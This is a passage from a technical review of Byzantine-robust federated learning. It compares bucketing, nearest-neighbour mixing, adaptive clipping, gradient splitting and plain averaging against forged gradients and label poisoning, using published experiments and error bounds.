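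Allouah and colleagues also tried three more rules on MNIST with four, six and eight Byzantine workers: MultiKrum, minimum diameter averaging, and the mean around the median, which averages the values closest to the median in each coordinate. They report that NNM performed consistently well with all three. With four Byzantine workers and all three levels of heterogeneity, they reached the same conclusions when workers used all their data in every round, so NNM's advantage on MNIST does not depend on mini-batch noise.

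### Bucketing at the edge of its range

In all these experiments, Allouah and colleagues set the bucket size to the largest value their formula allows, which left little margin. A median fails once half of its inputs are contaminated, so the last column of the table shows how many more contaminated buckets it could have withstood.

| Experiment | Workers | Byzantine | Bucket size | Contaminated buckets, at most | Margin |
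|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues, MNIST | 25 | 5 | 2 | 5 of 13 | 1 |
| Allouah and colleagues, MNIST | 17 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| Allouah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17 | 2 | 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Allouah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 9 | 1 |

The two coordinate-wise rules have identical rows in the MNIST table because there is no margin, so after bucketing the trimmed mean keeps only the median. The same happens with two Byzantine workers on CIFAR-10.

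A rough calculation shows why this matters under ALIE. Suppose the honest values in each coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the other coordinates, and all attackers send the same value, far above the honest ones. With 17 workers, four of them attackers, the median of the raw messages is the fifth largest of the 13 honest values, which on average lies about $0.39\sigma$ above the honest mean.

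With buckets of two, the attackers land in four different buckets in 66% of rounds. In those rounds, the median is the largest of the five clean averages. Averaging in pairs brings the honest inputs closer together, but the output moves from near their middle to their upper extreme.

Against NNM, attackers have to keep their messages within about one standard deviation $\sigma$ of the mean in each coordinate, or those messages won't be among the honest workers' nearest neighbours. Four forged messages among the 13 averaged then shift each coordinate of a mixed vector by at most about $\frac{4}{13}\sigma$. The table gives the average shift of the coordinate-wise median for both Byzantine minorities.

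| Pre-aggregation | 4 of 17 Byzantine | 2 of 17 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.39\sigma$ | $0.17\sigma$ |
| Buckets of two | $0.7\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ |
| Buckets of four | not allowed | $0.5\sigma$ |
| NNM | $0.31\sigma$ | $0.13\sigma$ |

The first column ranks the three options in the same order as their MNIST accuracies with the coordinate-wise median under ALIE, which were 80.5% with NNM, 68.7% with the median alone and 55.9% with bucketing. The second column suggests that buckets of two would have halved the shift on CIFAR-10. Seventeen messages don't divide evenly into buckets of four, so one message is left in a bucket by itself and keeps its full variance. The calculation assumes that all workers draw from the same distribution, so it is also consistent with the collapse of bucketing at $\alpha=10$.

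The model is too crude for finer distinctions. It predicts a shift of $0.48\sigma$ for the trimmed mean without pre-aggregation, which is larger than the median's, although the trimmed mean scored higher under ALIE. It also omits the main benefit of bucketing, which is to reduce the median's error when honest values are skewed or clustered. That benefit may explain why bucketing helped both coordinate-wise rules so much under label flipping, sign flipping and mimic.

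The proved coefficients follow a similar pattern. The medians' coefficient is 8.3 for 17 inputs with four Byzantine ones, but 100 for nine inputs with four contaminated ones, and halving the variance cannot make up for that increase. With two Byzantine workers, the coefficient is 5.3 without buckets and, after allowing for the lower variance, roughly 4 with buckets of two and 9 with buckets of four. Judged by these bounds, smaller buckets would have helped on CIFAR-10.

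Choosing the largest allowed bucket follows the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues, but they usually used buckets of two. A comparison with buckets of two and two Byzantine workers would have been fairer to the method they recommended. Their preferred combination also included centred clipping, which the NNM experiments did not test. The experiments did test their fallback for servers that lack a suitable clipping radius, the geometric median with bucketing and momentum, which fell to 39.8%.

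### The milder test in the bucketing paper

Karimireddy and colleagues tested five attacks and got much better results for bucketing. Five of their 25 workers were Byzantine, a fifth instead of nearly a quarter, which left a margin of one bucket. The difference is modest, though, because all five Byzantine workers still land in separate buckets in about 63% of rounds.

Under the mimic attack, Krum reached 37.3% accuracy in the bucketing paper and 86.8% in the NNM paper, although the NNM paper has the larger share of attackers. With bucketing, the figures are 53.2% and 94.9%. The experiments also differ in other ways. Karimireddy and colleagues split the images strictly by class and ran this test without momentum for 600 rounds. Allouah and colleagues drew class proportions at random, used momentum, trained for 800 rounds and reported the best accuracy reached during training. Accuracies can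 therefore be meaningfully compared only within each paper.

This also limits how well the experiments can test a prediction from the ten-worker example, where bucketing had a much smaller error than NNM against copied messages. In the NNM experiments, the two methods are within about three points of each other under mimic, whichever aggregation rule follows. The attack does too little damage in this set-up to reveal a difference. A test on data split strictly by class would be more informative, because mimic is much more harmful there.

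### How hard the attackers tried

The strength of the attacks probably matters more than the difference between four attackers in 17 and five in 25. Allouah and colleagues tuned ALIE and inner-product manipulation in every round, whereas a fixed strength can be far too small. In the formula for ALIE given by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, the largest shift $z$ that still hides among honest workers satisfies

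$$\Phi(z)<\frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$. For 17 workers, this gives $z\approx0.29$ with four Byzantine workers and only 0.08 with two. Against NNM, a forged message can be up to about one standard deviation away in each coordinate and still enter the neighbourhoods. Against bucketing, a larger shift than that does more harm.

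Zhang and colleagues saw this weakness in their own experiments on CIFAR-10, where ALIE with the formula's value of $z$ lowered average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1% across the defences they tested. They concluded that attackers need to tune $z$ by hand. ALIE was thus almost harmless in this comparison, although in another on CIFAR-10 it reduced the accuracy of both medians with bucketing to the level of random guessing. The two comparisons also used different models and training methods.

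Tuning the attack makes the comparison between the two methods fairer in one respect, because each is tested at the attack strength that harms it most. But it may also favour NNM. Allouah and colleagues describe the search as maximising the distance between the server's output and the honest mean. With bucketing, this output depends on the server's random order. If the search used that same order, the attackers had information about bucketing that they could not have in practice. They could not gain this advantage against NNM, because it uses no randomness.

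For both methods, the tuning changes only the strength of an attack along a fixed direction, and all attackers send the same vector. An attacker who studied NNM could also choose the direction, for example to push out the messages of honest workers with rare classes. The search also maximises the error in a single round, which may not do the most damage over a whole run. The worst accuracies in the MNIST table are therefore the lowest across five attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them further.

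### Scoring by the best moment

Reporting the highest test accuracy from each run makes every method look better than it would in use. A model that reached 80% in round 300 and then collapsed would still score 80%. A server without trusted test data could not tell when to stop, so it would have to keep the final model or pick one by some other criterion.

In the MNIST experiment, the learning rate fell from 0.75 to about 0.05, so a late collapse was less likely than with a constant rate. Scoring methods by their best accuracy during training may still bias the comparison, because it helps methods with unstable accuracy most. Allouah and colleagues found bucketing less stable than NNM on CIFAR-10, so scoring by final accuracy might well increase NNM's lead.

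The difficulty of the workers' data also varied from run to run. For the coordinate-wise median with bucketing under inner-product manipulation, five runs had a mean of 42.8% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the mean combines fairly good runs with very bad ones. NNM raised the mean to 75.2% and reduced the standard deviation to about nine points, so its advantage here is clear even with few runs.

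Finally, Allouah and colleagues limited the length of gradients during training, a common technique in deep learning, and they note that this may also have helped the robust rules. The reported accuracies may therefore be lower without it.

### Tests by other groups

Later papers repeat the conclusion in favour of NNM more often than they test it. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* contrasts NNM's determinism with bucketing's uneven benefit, and *ProDiGy* (2025) states that NNM requires more computation but improves robustness more. Both papers make these comparisons while reviewing earlier methods and do not base them on new experiments.

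Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) tested bucketing, but not NNM, on a larger scale in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They used 200 workers, of whom 10% to 40% were Byzantine, and compared their method with the geometric median, centred clipping and Bulyan, each with and without bucketing. (Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of messages and then averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate.) To create heterogeneity, they divided the workers into ten groups, one for each class, and sent each image to the group for its class with probability 0.6 or 0.9.

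Bucketing did not stop the geometric median or centred clipping from failing. On MNIST, both deteriorated markedly as the share of Byzantine workers grew, with or without buckets. Under a combination of two attacks, again with or without buckets, the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy as heterogeneity increased, and centred clipping diverged. On CIFAR-10 with 40% Byzantine workers and strong heterogeneity, both rules diverged under an attack that reversed the gradients, while the best of the other existing defences reached 56.2% accuracy.

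These failures are only weak evidence against bucketing. At 40%, the limit on bucket size rules out bucketing, because even buckets of two would leave about 64% of the averages contaminated. At 30%, the figure is 51%. The geometric median also failed without buckets, although it can in theory withstand any minority, so bucketing was not the only cause. The result for centred clipping is more relevant, because Karimireddy and colleagues recommended using that rule with bucketing. It suggests that their success on MNIST does not necessarily extend to other attacks and larger Byzantine shares. An unsuitable clipping radius could also explain the divergence.

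At first sight, the broadest comparison looks much worse for bucketing. Zhang and colleagues built the FLPoison benchmark and tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 settings. The models were LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST and ResNet-18, a much deeper one, on CIFAR-10. The tests covered two training methods and data that were either identically distributed or divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, under eight attacks that forge messages, for the training method in which workers send a gradient every round.

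| Defence | MNIST, iid | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, iid | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Krum with bucketing | 52.1 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |

Bucketing had the lowest accuracy of all defences on each dataset, averaged over both training methods. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a server that applies the robust rule, by default Krum, within each bucket, whereas the original method of Karimireddy and colleagues averages the messages within each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. In a bucket of two messages, Krum has no useful way to choose between them, so an implementation that follows Zhang and colleagues' description would lose most of the protection.

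The same benchmark also tested attacks that only falsify training data. On identically distributed MNIST, plain averaging reached 95.2% accuracy under these attacks and Krum 94.5%, but bucketing reached only 45.3%. Such attacks barely affect overall accuracy, and averaging a few similar honest messages should not halve it. The most likely explanation is a fault in the procedure or its settings, so the low scores are weak evidence about bucketing as its inventors defined it.

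There is less independent evidence for NNM. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, NNM makes aggregators more robust under heterogeneity when only a small fraction of the workers are Byzantine. In the paper's MNIST experiments, described earlier, NNM failed with three aggregation rules when 30% of the workers were Byzantine and more than 80% of the data were split by label. The strong results at $\alpha=0.1$ with four attackers among 17 workers therefore do not carry over to every case of extreme heterogeneity.

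CIFAR-10 with extreme heterogeneity is a natural next test, since the NNM experiments stopped at $\alpha=1$. In *SpectralKrum*, Krum without pre-aggregation averaged 26–28% accuracy across attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$. That leaves much room for either method to help, but the MNIST results don't indicate how much either would.

### Shared benchmark code

Most of these disagreements come from groups writing their own code and choosing their own attacks, bucket sizes and scores. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) say in *ByzFL* that this is why progress in the field is hard to track. Their open-source Python library includes the standard aggregation rules, with bucketing, NNM and two forms of clipping as pre-aggregation steps, so that researchers can combine and test them in the same training runs. They criticise Blades, an earlier benchmark, because it reproduces its own paper's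 experiments but isn't designed to be extended.

One configuration file sets an experiment's number of workers, data distribution, defences and attacks. The library includes tuned versions of ALIE and inner-product manipulation that search for the most damaging attack strength, as in the NNM paper. Its aggregation rules and attacks also work on plain vectors, so a researcher can measure the error of one round without training a model.

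The library scores defences by *worst-case maximal accuracy*. For each attack in the configuration, it records the highest test accuracy reached during training, then reports the lowest of these. This makes it harder to report only the attacks a defence handles well. However, the score still has the problem of using each run's best accuracy, and the test is only as demanding as the attacks the researcher chooses.

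Among the studies discussed here, only the NNM paper compares NNM with bucketing directly. González and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the NNM paper, do not report such a comparison. Parsa and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested bucketing but not NNM, so their experiments with larger groups of workers and deeper models do not show which method is better.

Even for a single defence, the result can depend on which attacks are tested. In an example from the library's documentation paper, with ten honest workers, two Byzantine ones and highly heterogeneous MNIST data, the trimmed mean with clipping and NNM did well against tuned ALIE but poorly against two other attacks. In the NNM paper's MNIST experiment, however, tuned ALIE hurt the trimmed mean with NNM more than any other attack tested.

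## When plain averaging beats robust aggregation

The guarantees for robust aggregators assume that a Byzantine worker can send any vector, but many realistic attackers can do much less. If a spam filter learns from users' mail, a malicious user can mark spam as legitimate, but the mail program still computes the gradient and sends it. In this weaker attack, called *label poisoning*, a worker follows the training protocol exactly, but some or all of its labels are wrong. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that plain averaging can be the better choice against label poisoning, provided that honest workers hold very different data.

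### How far a wrong label can push

In the earlier example of a single weight in a digit classifier, two honest workers with sevens send −0.9 and 18 with other digits send 0.02, so the honest mean is −0.072. Suppose five more workers hold sevens but label them all as twos. An image contributes $(p-y)h$, so with $y=0$, $p=0.1$ and $h=1$ these workers send 0.1.

- The plain average of the 25 messages is $(20\times(-0.072)+5\times0.1)/25\approx-0.038$. It is about half as long as it should be, but it has the right sign.
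- The trimmed mean with $f=5$ drops all five poisoned values and the five smallest values, among them both −0.9s. It returns 0.02, which has the wrong sign, and so does the median.

The trimmed mean thus removes every poisoned message but still moves the weight in the wrong direction. At this stage of training, reversing the plain average would take 15 workers sending such messages, but a single Byzantine worker could do it by sending the value 2.

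The limit exists because a label enters the gradient only through $y$. In softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer, the formula above applies to every weight, and $p-y$ lies between −1 and 1 whatever the label. An attacker who cannot change the image therefore cannot make the gradient arbitrarily long. Peng and colleagues turn this into an assumption. For every model $\theta$ and every poisoned worker $j$, with $\tilde{\mathcal L}_j$ the loss on its false labels,

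$$\lVert\nabla\tilde{\mathcal L}_j(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert\le A.$$

For softmax regression on non-negative features, such as pixel values, they prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the norm of the largest average feature vector of any worker, where $K$ is the number of classes. For deeper networks they have only measurements, in which the distance stayed bounded throughout training.

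### The two error bounds

The plain average of all $n$ messages differs from the honest mean by $\delta$ times the distance between the poisoned workers' mean and the honest mean, so by at most $\delta A$. With full gradients, the descent argument used earlier for robust rules then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta_{t-1})\rVert^2\le\delta^2A^2+\frac{2L\Delta}{T}.$$

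For a robust rule, the first term is $\kappa G^2$, where $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$, which is of order $\delta$. If $A$ is about as large as the honest spread $G$, the mean's error is of order $\delta^2$, while the robust guarantee is of order $\delta$. With one poisoned worker in ten, the mean's error is $0.01\,A^2$ and the robust guarantee is at best $0.125\,G^2$.

Whether $A$ is comparable to the honest spread depends on the data. When each worker holds its own class, the two distances should be similar, because a poisoned worker with images from one class is no more unusual than an honest one. When all workers draw from the same mixture, the honest gradients nearly agree and the poisoned one stands out, which favours the robust rules. Peng and colleagues measured both distances during training and found this pattern. Their proof for softmax regression is looser, since with nine honest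 workers, ten classes and similar image norms, it allows $A$ to be about eight times the largest honest distance. A ratio that large would remove most of the mean's advantage.

Their own comparison uses that largest distance, $\xi$, in place of $G$. They call a rule $\rho$-robust if its error is at most $\rho$ times the distance of the farthest honest message from the honest mean. The table shows the values their constants give for ten workers with $A=\xi$, in multiples of $\xi^2$. The FABA rule removes the message farthest from the current average, repeats this until it has removed $f$ messages, and averages the rest.

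| Rule | Squared-error bound | $f=1$ | $f=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| FABA | $\left(\frac{2\delta}{1-3\delta}\right)^2$ | 0.08 | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | $(n-f)\left(\frac{3\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2$ | 1.3 | 35 |
| Centred clipping | $24\,\delta$ | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Lower limit for any $\rho$-robust rule | $\left(\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2$, at most 1 | 0.016 | 0.56 |

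The factor $n-f$ for the trimmed mean appears in the proof but not in the paper's summary of the results. Using the coefficient of Allouah and colleagues avoids this factor and gives 0.84 and 7.9 instead. Without it, the trimmed mean and FABA also have errors of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ when poisoned workers are rare. The mean's advantages over them by this measure are a smaller constant and a bound that stays finite as $\delta$ approaches one half or one third. Its proved error is of smaller order only when compared with that of centred clipping.

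Peng and colleagues also use the two-worlds method to prove that no algorithm that treats all workers alike can guarantee an average squared gradient below $\delta^2\min(A,\xi)^2/8$. Plain averaging is therefore optimal up to a constant when $A$ is at most of order $\xi$. They first obtained such bounds for full gradients and later extended them to mini-batches with worker momentum.

### Poisoned labels and poisoned data

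Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They conclude that defending against Byzantine workers is not excessive even if attackers can only corrupt their data. When $f$ workers may train on arbitrary data, no first-order method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of $\delta G^2/\mu$. The trimmed mean with worker momentum attains this order even against Byzantine workers.

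The results differ because the attacker can change different things in each. In the hard case of Farhadkhani and colleagues, the two groups of workers hold data whose optima lie $\frac{G}{\mu}\sqrt{n/f}$ apart, so their gradients differ by $G/\sqrt\delta$. This difference grows without limit as poisoned workers become rarer, which a fixed $A$ rules out. The mean's $\delta^2A^2$ stays below $\delta G^2$ if $A<G/\sqrt\delta$, or about $3.2\,G$ when a tenth of the workers are poisoned. An attacker who can also alter the images can exceed any such limit, for instance by multiplying the pixel values by a thousand, unless the server restricts the inputs it accepts.

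Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider corruption spread across all workers, with $b$ of the $m$ examples on each worker corrupted. This adds an error of order $\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, which depends on the variation within a worker's data and not on the differences between workers. When heterogeneity is strong, a few wholly corrupted workers therefore do more harm than the same share of corrupted examples spread across all workers.

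### Ten workers, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One of ten workers was poisoned. It either flipped its labels in the usual way or, in a dynamic version, replaced each with the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter, which is designed to counter label flipping by clustering the gradients and discarding the smaller, denser cluster.

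When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule on both datasets and under both attacks. This was generally still true with two or three poisoned workers. With shuffled data, most rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, but for softmax regression the mean was clearly worse than the others.

However, the one-class split is a weak test of a defence. With ten workers and ten classes, only the poisoned worker holds its class. A server that identified and excluded it would have no examples of that digit and could reach only about 90% test accuracy. With three poisoned workers, the ceiling is about 70%. Perfect detection therefore gains little over averaging in this set-up.

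A second experiment, with the two-layer network on MNIST, is more informative because it varies both the heterogeneity and the share of labels that the poisoned worker flips. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the settings.

| $\alpha$ | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
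| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The mean was best in 21 of the 36 settings. It won all six without flipped labels and 15 of the 30 with them. Its wins under attack varied with heterogeneity as the theory predicts, from none at $\alpha=5$ to all at $\alpha=0.01$.

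The mean led at $\alpha=0.01$ because it was more accurate before any labels were flipped, not because it resisted poisoning better. Flipping all the labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, the same drop as for FABA and a larger one than for the other three rules. Without any flipped labels, the trimmed mean was already 14 points behind the mean, and FABA and LFighter were eight points behind. This is the failure without attackers described earlier. FABA removes exactly one worker here, and losing one worker's class out of ten would lower accuracy by about eight points.

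In the rows for complete flipping at $\alpha=0.1$ and $0.03$, LFighter reached 94% or more, 11 points higher than mean aggregation. At $\alpha=0.03$ it reached only 83.1% when the worker flipped 80% of its labels, so the stronger attack harmed it less, presumably because the poisoned gradient had become distinct enough to isolate. Peng and colleagues report a single figure per setting without a standard deviation, so differences of a point or less mean little.

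They cite bucketing and NNM but did not test either, so the mean has beaten robust rules only when those rules were used without these remedies. NNM might close much of the gap. If ten gradients are all about equally far apart, NNM with $f=1$ replaces each with the average of nine of them, which is nearly the plain average. With $A=\xi$ and unrelated directions, the squared error of such a mixed vector is at most $2\xi^2/81$, or about $0.025\,\xi^2$, compared with $0.01\,\xi^2$ for the mean. In the MNIST comparison by Allouah and colleagues, rules with NNM reached 93–95% accuracy under label flipping, but they did not test plain averaging under attack.

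### Later work

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) extends the argument to networks without a server, where each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours. If the averaging weights are balanced, so that every worker's model counts equally overall, the network's average model changes as if a server had averaged all the updates. The error remains of order $\delta^2A^2$ whatever the shape of the network. A robust rule is applied to only one neighbourhood at a time, so its error depends on the largest poisoned fraction $\delta_{\max}$ around any honest worker. For very heterogeneous data, the best error the paper proves for a broad class of robust rules is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$.

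In one test network, one of ten workers is poisoned but makes up a third of some neighbourhoods, so the ratio of the two orders is $(10/3)^2\approx11$. On this network, the mean was the most accurate rule for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) when each worker held ten classes of its own, but some robust rules did better when the data was shuffled. The main comparison again did not include bucketing or NNM.

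Both papers test simple label flips, but a cleverer attacker can do more damage with the same access. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the attacker choose, in every round, the label flips that turn the averaged gradient farthest from the honest direction. For softmax regression with plain averaging, they prove that this is the attacker's best possible choice in a single round. The attack generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. It also harmed a two-layer network trained with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, almost as much as an ALIE attack did. The bound $\delta^2A^2$ still holds because it covers any choice of labels, but real attacks may come closer to it than those Peng and colleagues tested. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi divided the data evenly at random, so their results do not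 show which rule would work best under heterogeneity.

### Choosing without knowing the attacker

The case for the mean depends on every worker running the correct software on valid inputs. That assumption may be reasonable when a company controls the machines and outsiders only supply labels, but not when the workers are phones or computers whose owners can change the program. A single enormous gradient is enough to ruin a plain average, and a hardware fault can produce one without any attacker. A server usually cannot tell in advance which kind of failure it will face.

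An operator who is unsure about the attacker also risks far less with centred clipping than with the mean, because clipping limits how far any one worker can move the result. In the 36 settings above, centred clipping was never more than five points behind the mean, and at $\alpha=0.05$ with all labels flipped it was almost four points ahead. It did less well on CIFAR-10, where it was worse than the other rules under the dynamic attack, even with shuffled data.

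## Clipping, splitting and other ways to handle heterogeneous messages

Bucketing and NNM average messages before aggregation. A server can also clip the messages, split them into pieces and score each piece, look for a structure that honest messages share, or minimise a different loss. The limit of order $\delta G^2$ applies to these methods too, unless they assume more about the honest data or the starting model, so their success depends largely on whether the extra assumption holds.

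### Clipping the longest messages

The NNM experiments limited the length of gradients, which may have contributed to their good results. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, study this effect. With a fixed threshold $C$, the server replaces each message $x$ by

$$\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert x\rVert}\Big)\,x$$

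and then aggregates as usual. Centred clipping, by contrast, shortens a message's deviation from a guess and then averages.

In an MNIST experiment with ten honest workers, three Byzantine workers and extreme heterogeneity, clipping at a fixed threshold of $C=2$ protected the trimmed mean with NNM against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping. A fixed threshold breaks the $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee, as a fixed radius does for centred clipping. If all honest workers send the same vector of length $2C$, the guarantee requires the server to return that vector, but with clipping it returns only half of it.

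Adaptive robust clipping (ARC) therefore derives the threshold from the messages. In each round, the server

1. sorts the $n$ messages by length;
2. computes $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$;
3. shortens the $k$ longest messages to the length of the next longest;
4. passes all $n$ messages on to NNM or directly to the aggregator.

With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, $k$ is 6. In general $k$ is at least $f$, so at least $f+1$ messages are as long as the threshold or longer, and at least one of them must be honest. Attackers therefore can't raise the threshold above the length of the longest honest message. Because $k$ is also smaller than $n-f$, at least one honest message keeps its full length.

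This second property preserves the guarantee. Clipping shifts the honest mean only if some honest messages are longer than the threshold, and since others are not, the honest messages must differ. If the server clips $h$ of them, the squared shift is at most $h/(n-f-h)$ times the honest variance. Clipping also never increases that variance. Since $h$ is at most $k$, a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has a coefficient of at most

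$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}$$

after ARC. For the geometric median with NNM, 17 workers and $f=4$, the bound rises from 23.0 to 23.9. Sorting and clipping take on the order of $dn+n\log n$ operations, which is little compared with NNM's $dn^2$.

ARC thus weakens the guarantee slightly, but it helped greatly in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, only one of them Byzantine, and applied NNM in every run. Their data was much more heterogeneous than in the NNM paper's CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives worst-case maximal accuracy over five attacks, in per cent.

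| Aggregator, with NNM | $\alpha=0.2$ | with ARC | $\alpha=0.075$ | with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| MultiKrum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% accuracy at $\alpha=0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha=0.075$. A single attacker therefore reduced accuracy substantially even with NNM, and ARC recovered most of the loss.

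On MNIST with ten honest workers and one attacker at $\alpha=0.1$, both the trimmed mean and the geometric median with NNM stayed below 65% accuracy, while adding ARC raised them to almost 98%. With an even more uneven split, ARC raised their accuracy from about 15% to more than 85%. At $\alpha=0.5$, ARC made little difference against up to three attackers, but it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80% when seven of 17 workers were attackers.

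These results suggest that clipping contributed to NNM's high accuracy in the original comparison. They don't show how much, because the numbers of workers and attackers differ.

### Why the starting model matters

The coefficient $\kappa$ cannot explain ARC's benefit, since ARC makes the bound on it larger. Allouah and colleagues instead consider the length of the aggregate. After ARC, no message is longer than the longest honest one, so the aggregate isn't either. (This requires an aggregator whose output is never longer than its longest input. The server can enforce this by shortening the output, which never moves it farther from the mean of the clipped honest messages.)

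Suppose two honest workers send $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and a Byzantine worker sends $(1,1)$. The coordinate-wise median is $(1,1)$, which has length 1.41, although both honest messages have length 1. Applying NNM before the median reduces the length only to 1.12. ARC alone shortens the forged message to about $(0.71,0.71)$. The median then returns this vector, which has length 1.

This limit matters most when honest gradients differ more as the model gets farther from the optimum, which the $B^2$ term allows. A bad step can then move the model to where honest gradients are longer and less alike, allowing an even worse step in the next round. With ARC, the longest honest gradient can grow by a factor of at most $1+\gamma L$ per round, and the proof uses a learning rate small enough to keep this growth bounded over the whole run. So if the honest gradients are short at the start, the $B^2$ term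 also stays bounded.

Under this condition, ARC with NNM has a finite error bound for any Byzantine minority, even when the Byzantine fraction exceeds the usual breakdown point of $1/(2+B^2)$. Small initial gradients rule out the examples that led to that limit, in which the honest optimum could be arbitrarily far from the starting model.

The theorem's constants are too large for it to explain the experimental results fully. Below the breakdown point, the theorem guarantees an improvement on the general lower bound only when the Byzantine fraction is extremely close to that point. With $B^2=2$, no group of fewer than 1,440 workers can meet this condition. The theory can explain why ARC helps most when there are many attackers and workers' data differ greatly, but not why it helps so much with 11 or 17 workers.

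Allouah and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by multiplying the usual initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. On MNIST with the most uneven split, ARC's advantage was about 70 percentage points at factor 1, noticeably smaller at factor 4, and gone at factor 5. Training also failed at factor 5 without attackers, so the condition on the starting model excludes few models that could have been trained even without an attack.

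ARC can suppress rare honest data, although they conclude that adding it has no downside. In the earlier example of a single weight, ARC with $f=5$ shortens the eight longest messages to 0.02, so the −0.9 from each of the two workers with sevens becomes −0.02. The mean of the honest messages alone then has the wrong sign. In a whole network, ARC preserves each gradient's direction because it scales all the components together, but a worker with unusually long gradients still loses influence.

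### Scoring gradients in pieces

In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, the robust aggregator no longer produces the final update. It only helps the server decide which messages to average. Their method, GAS, works as follows:

1. The server randomly divides the $d$ coordinates into $p$ groups and splits every gradient accordingly.
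2. It applies a robust aggregator to each group of coordinates separately.
3. It measures how far each worker's piece is from the aggregate of its group, and adds these distances up to obtain the worker's score.
4. It averages the $n-f$ complete gradients with the lowest scores.

Liu and colleagues designed GAS after examining which gradients existing rules keep. On CIFAR-10, rules that try to keep all honest gradients let in many more forged ones when the data were heterogeneous. Rules that keep fewer gradients excluded the forged ones but also lost honest ones, and their accuracy fell as well. GAS splits the gradients to make forged ones easier to detect, because they are harder to distinguish from honest ones when the vectors have millions of coordinates. It then averages $n-f$ complete gradients to avoid discarding too many honest ones.

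The analysis assumes that every honest worker's gradient lies within a fixed distance $\xi$ of the mean. With many groups and no sampling noise, the squared error is of order $\xi^2f^2/(n-f)^2$. This is consistent with the limit of order $\delta G^2$, because $\xi$ bounds the farthest honest worker's distance from the mean, while $G$ measures an average distance. In the two-worlds example, the farthest worker's squared distance is about $G^2/\delta$, so multiplying it by $\delta^2$ gives $\delta G^2$.

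Liu and colleagues compared GAS with bucketing on CIFAR-10, using 50 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and $\alpha=0.5$. GAS was more accurate in 35 of the 36 combinations of six rules and six attacks, all except the coordinate-wise median under ALIE, but in eight of those 35 the difference was less than one percentage point. The advantage depended strongly on the rule: averaged over the attacks, accuracy with MultiKrum was 56.0% for GAS and 47.1% for bucketing, while with the coordinate-wise median it was 54.4% and 52.0%. The experiments did not include NNM, which also averages $n-f$ messages and would have been a closer competitor.

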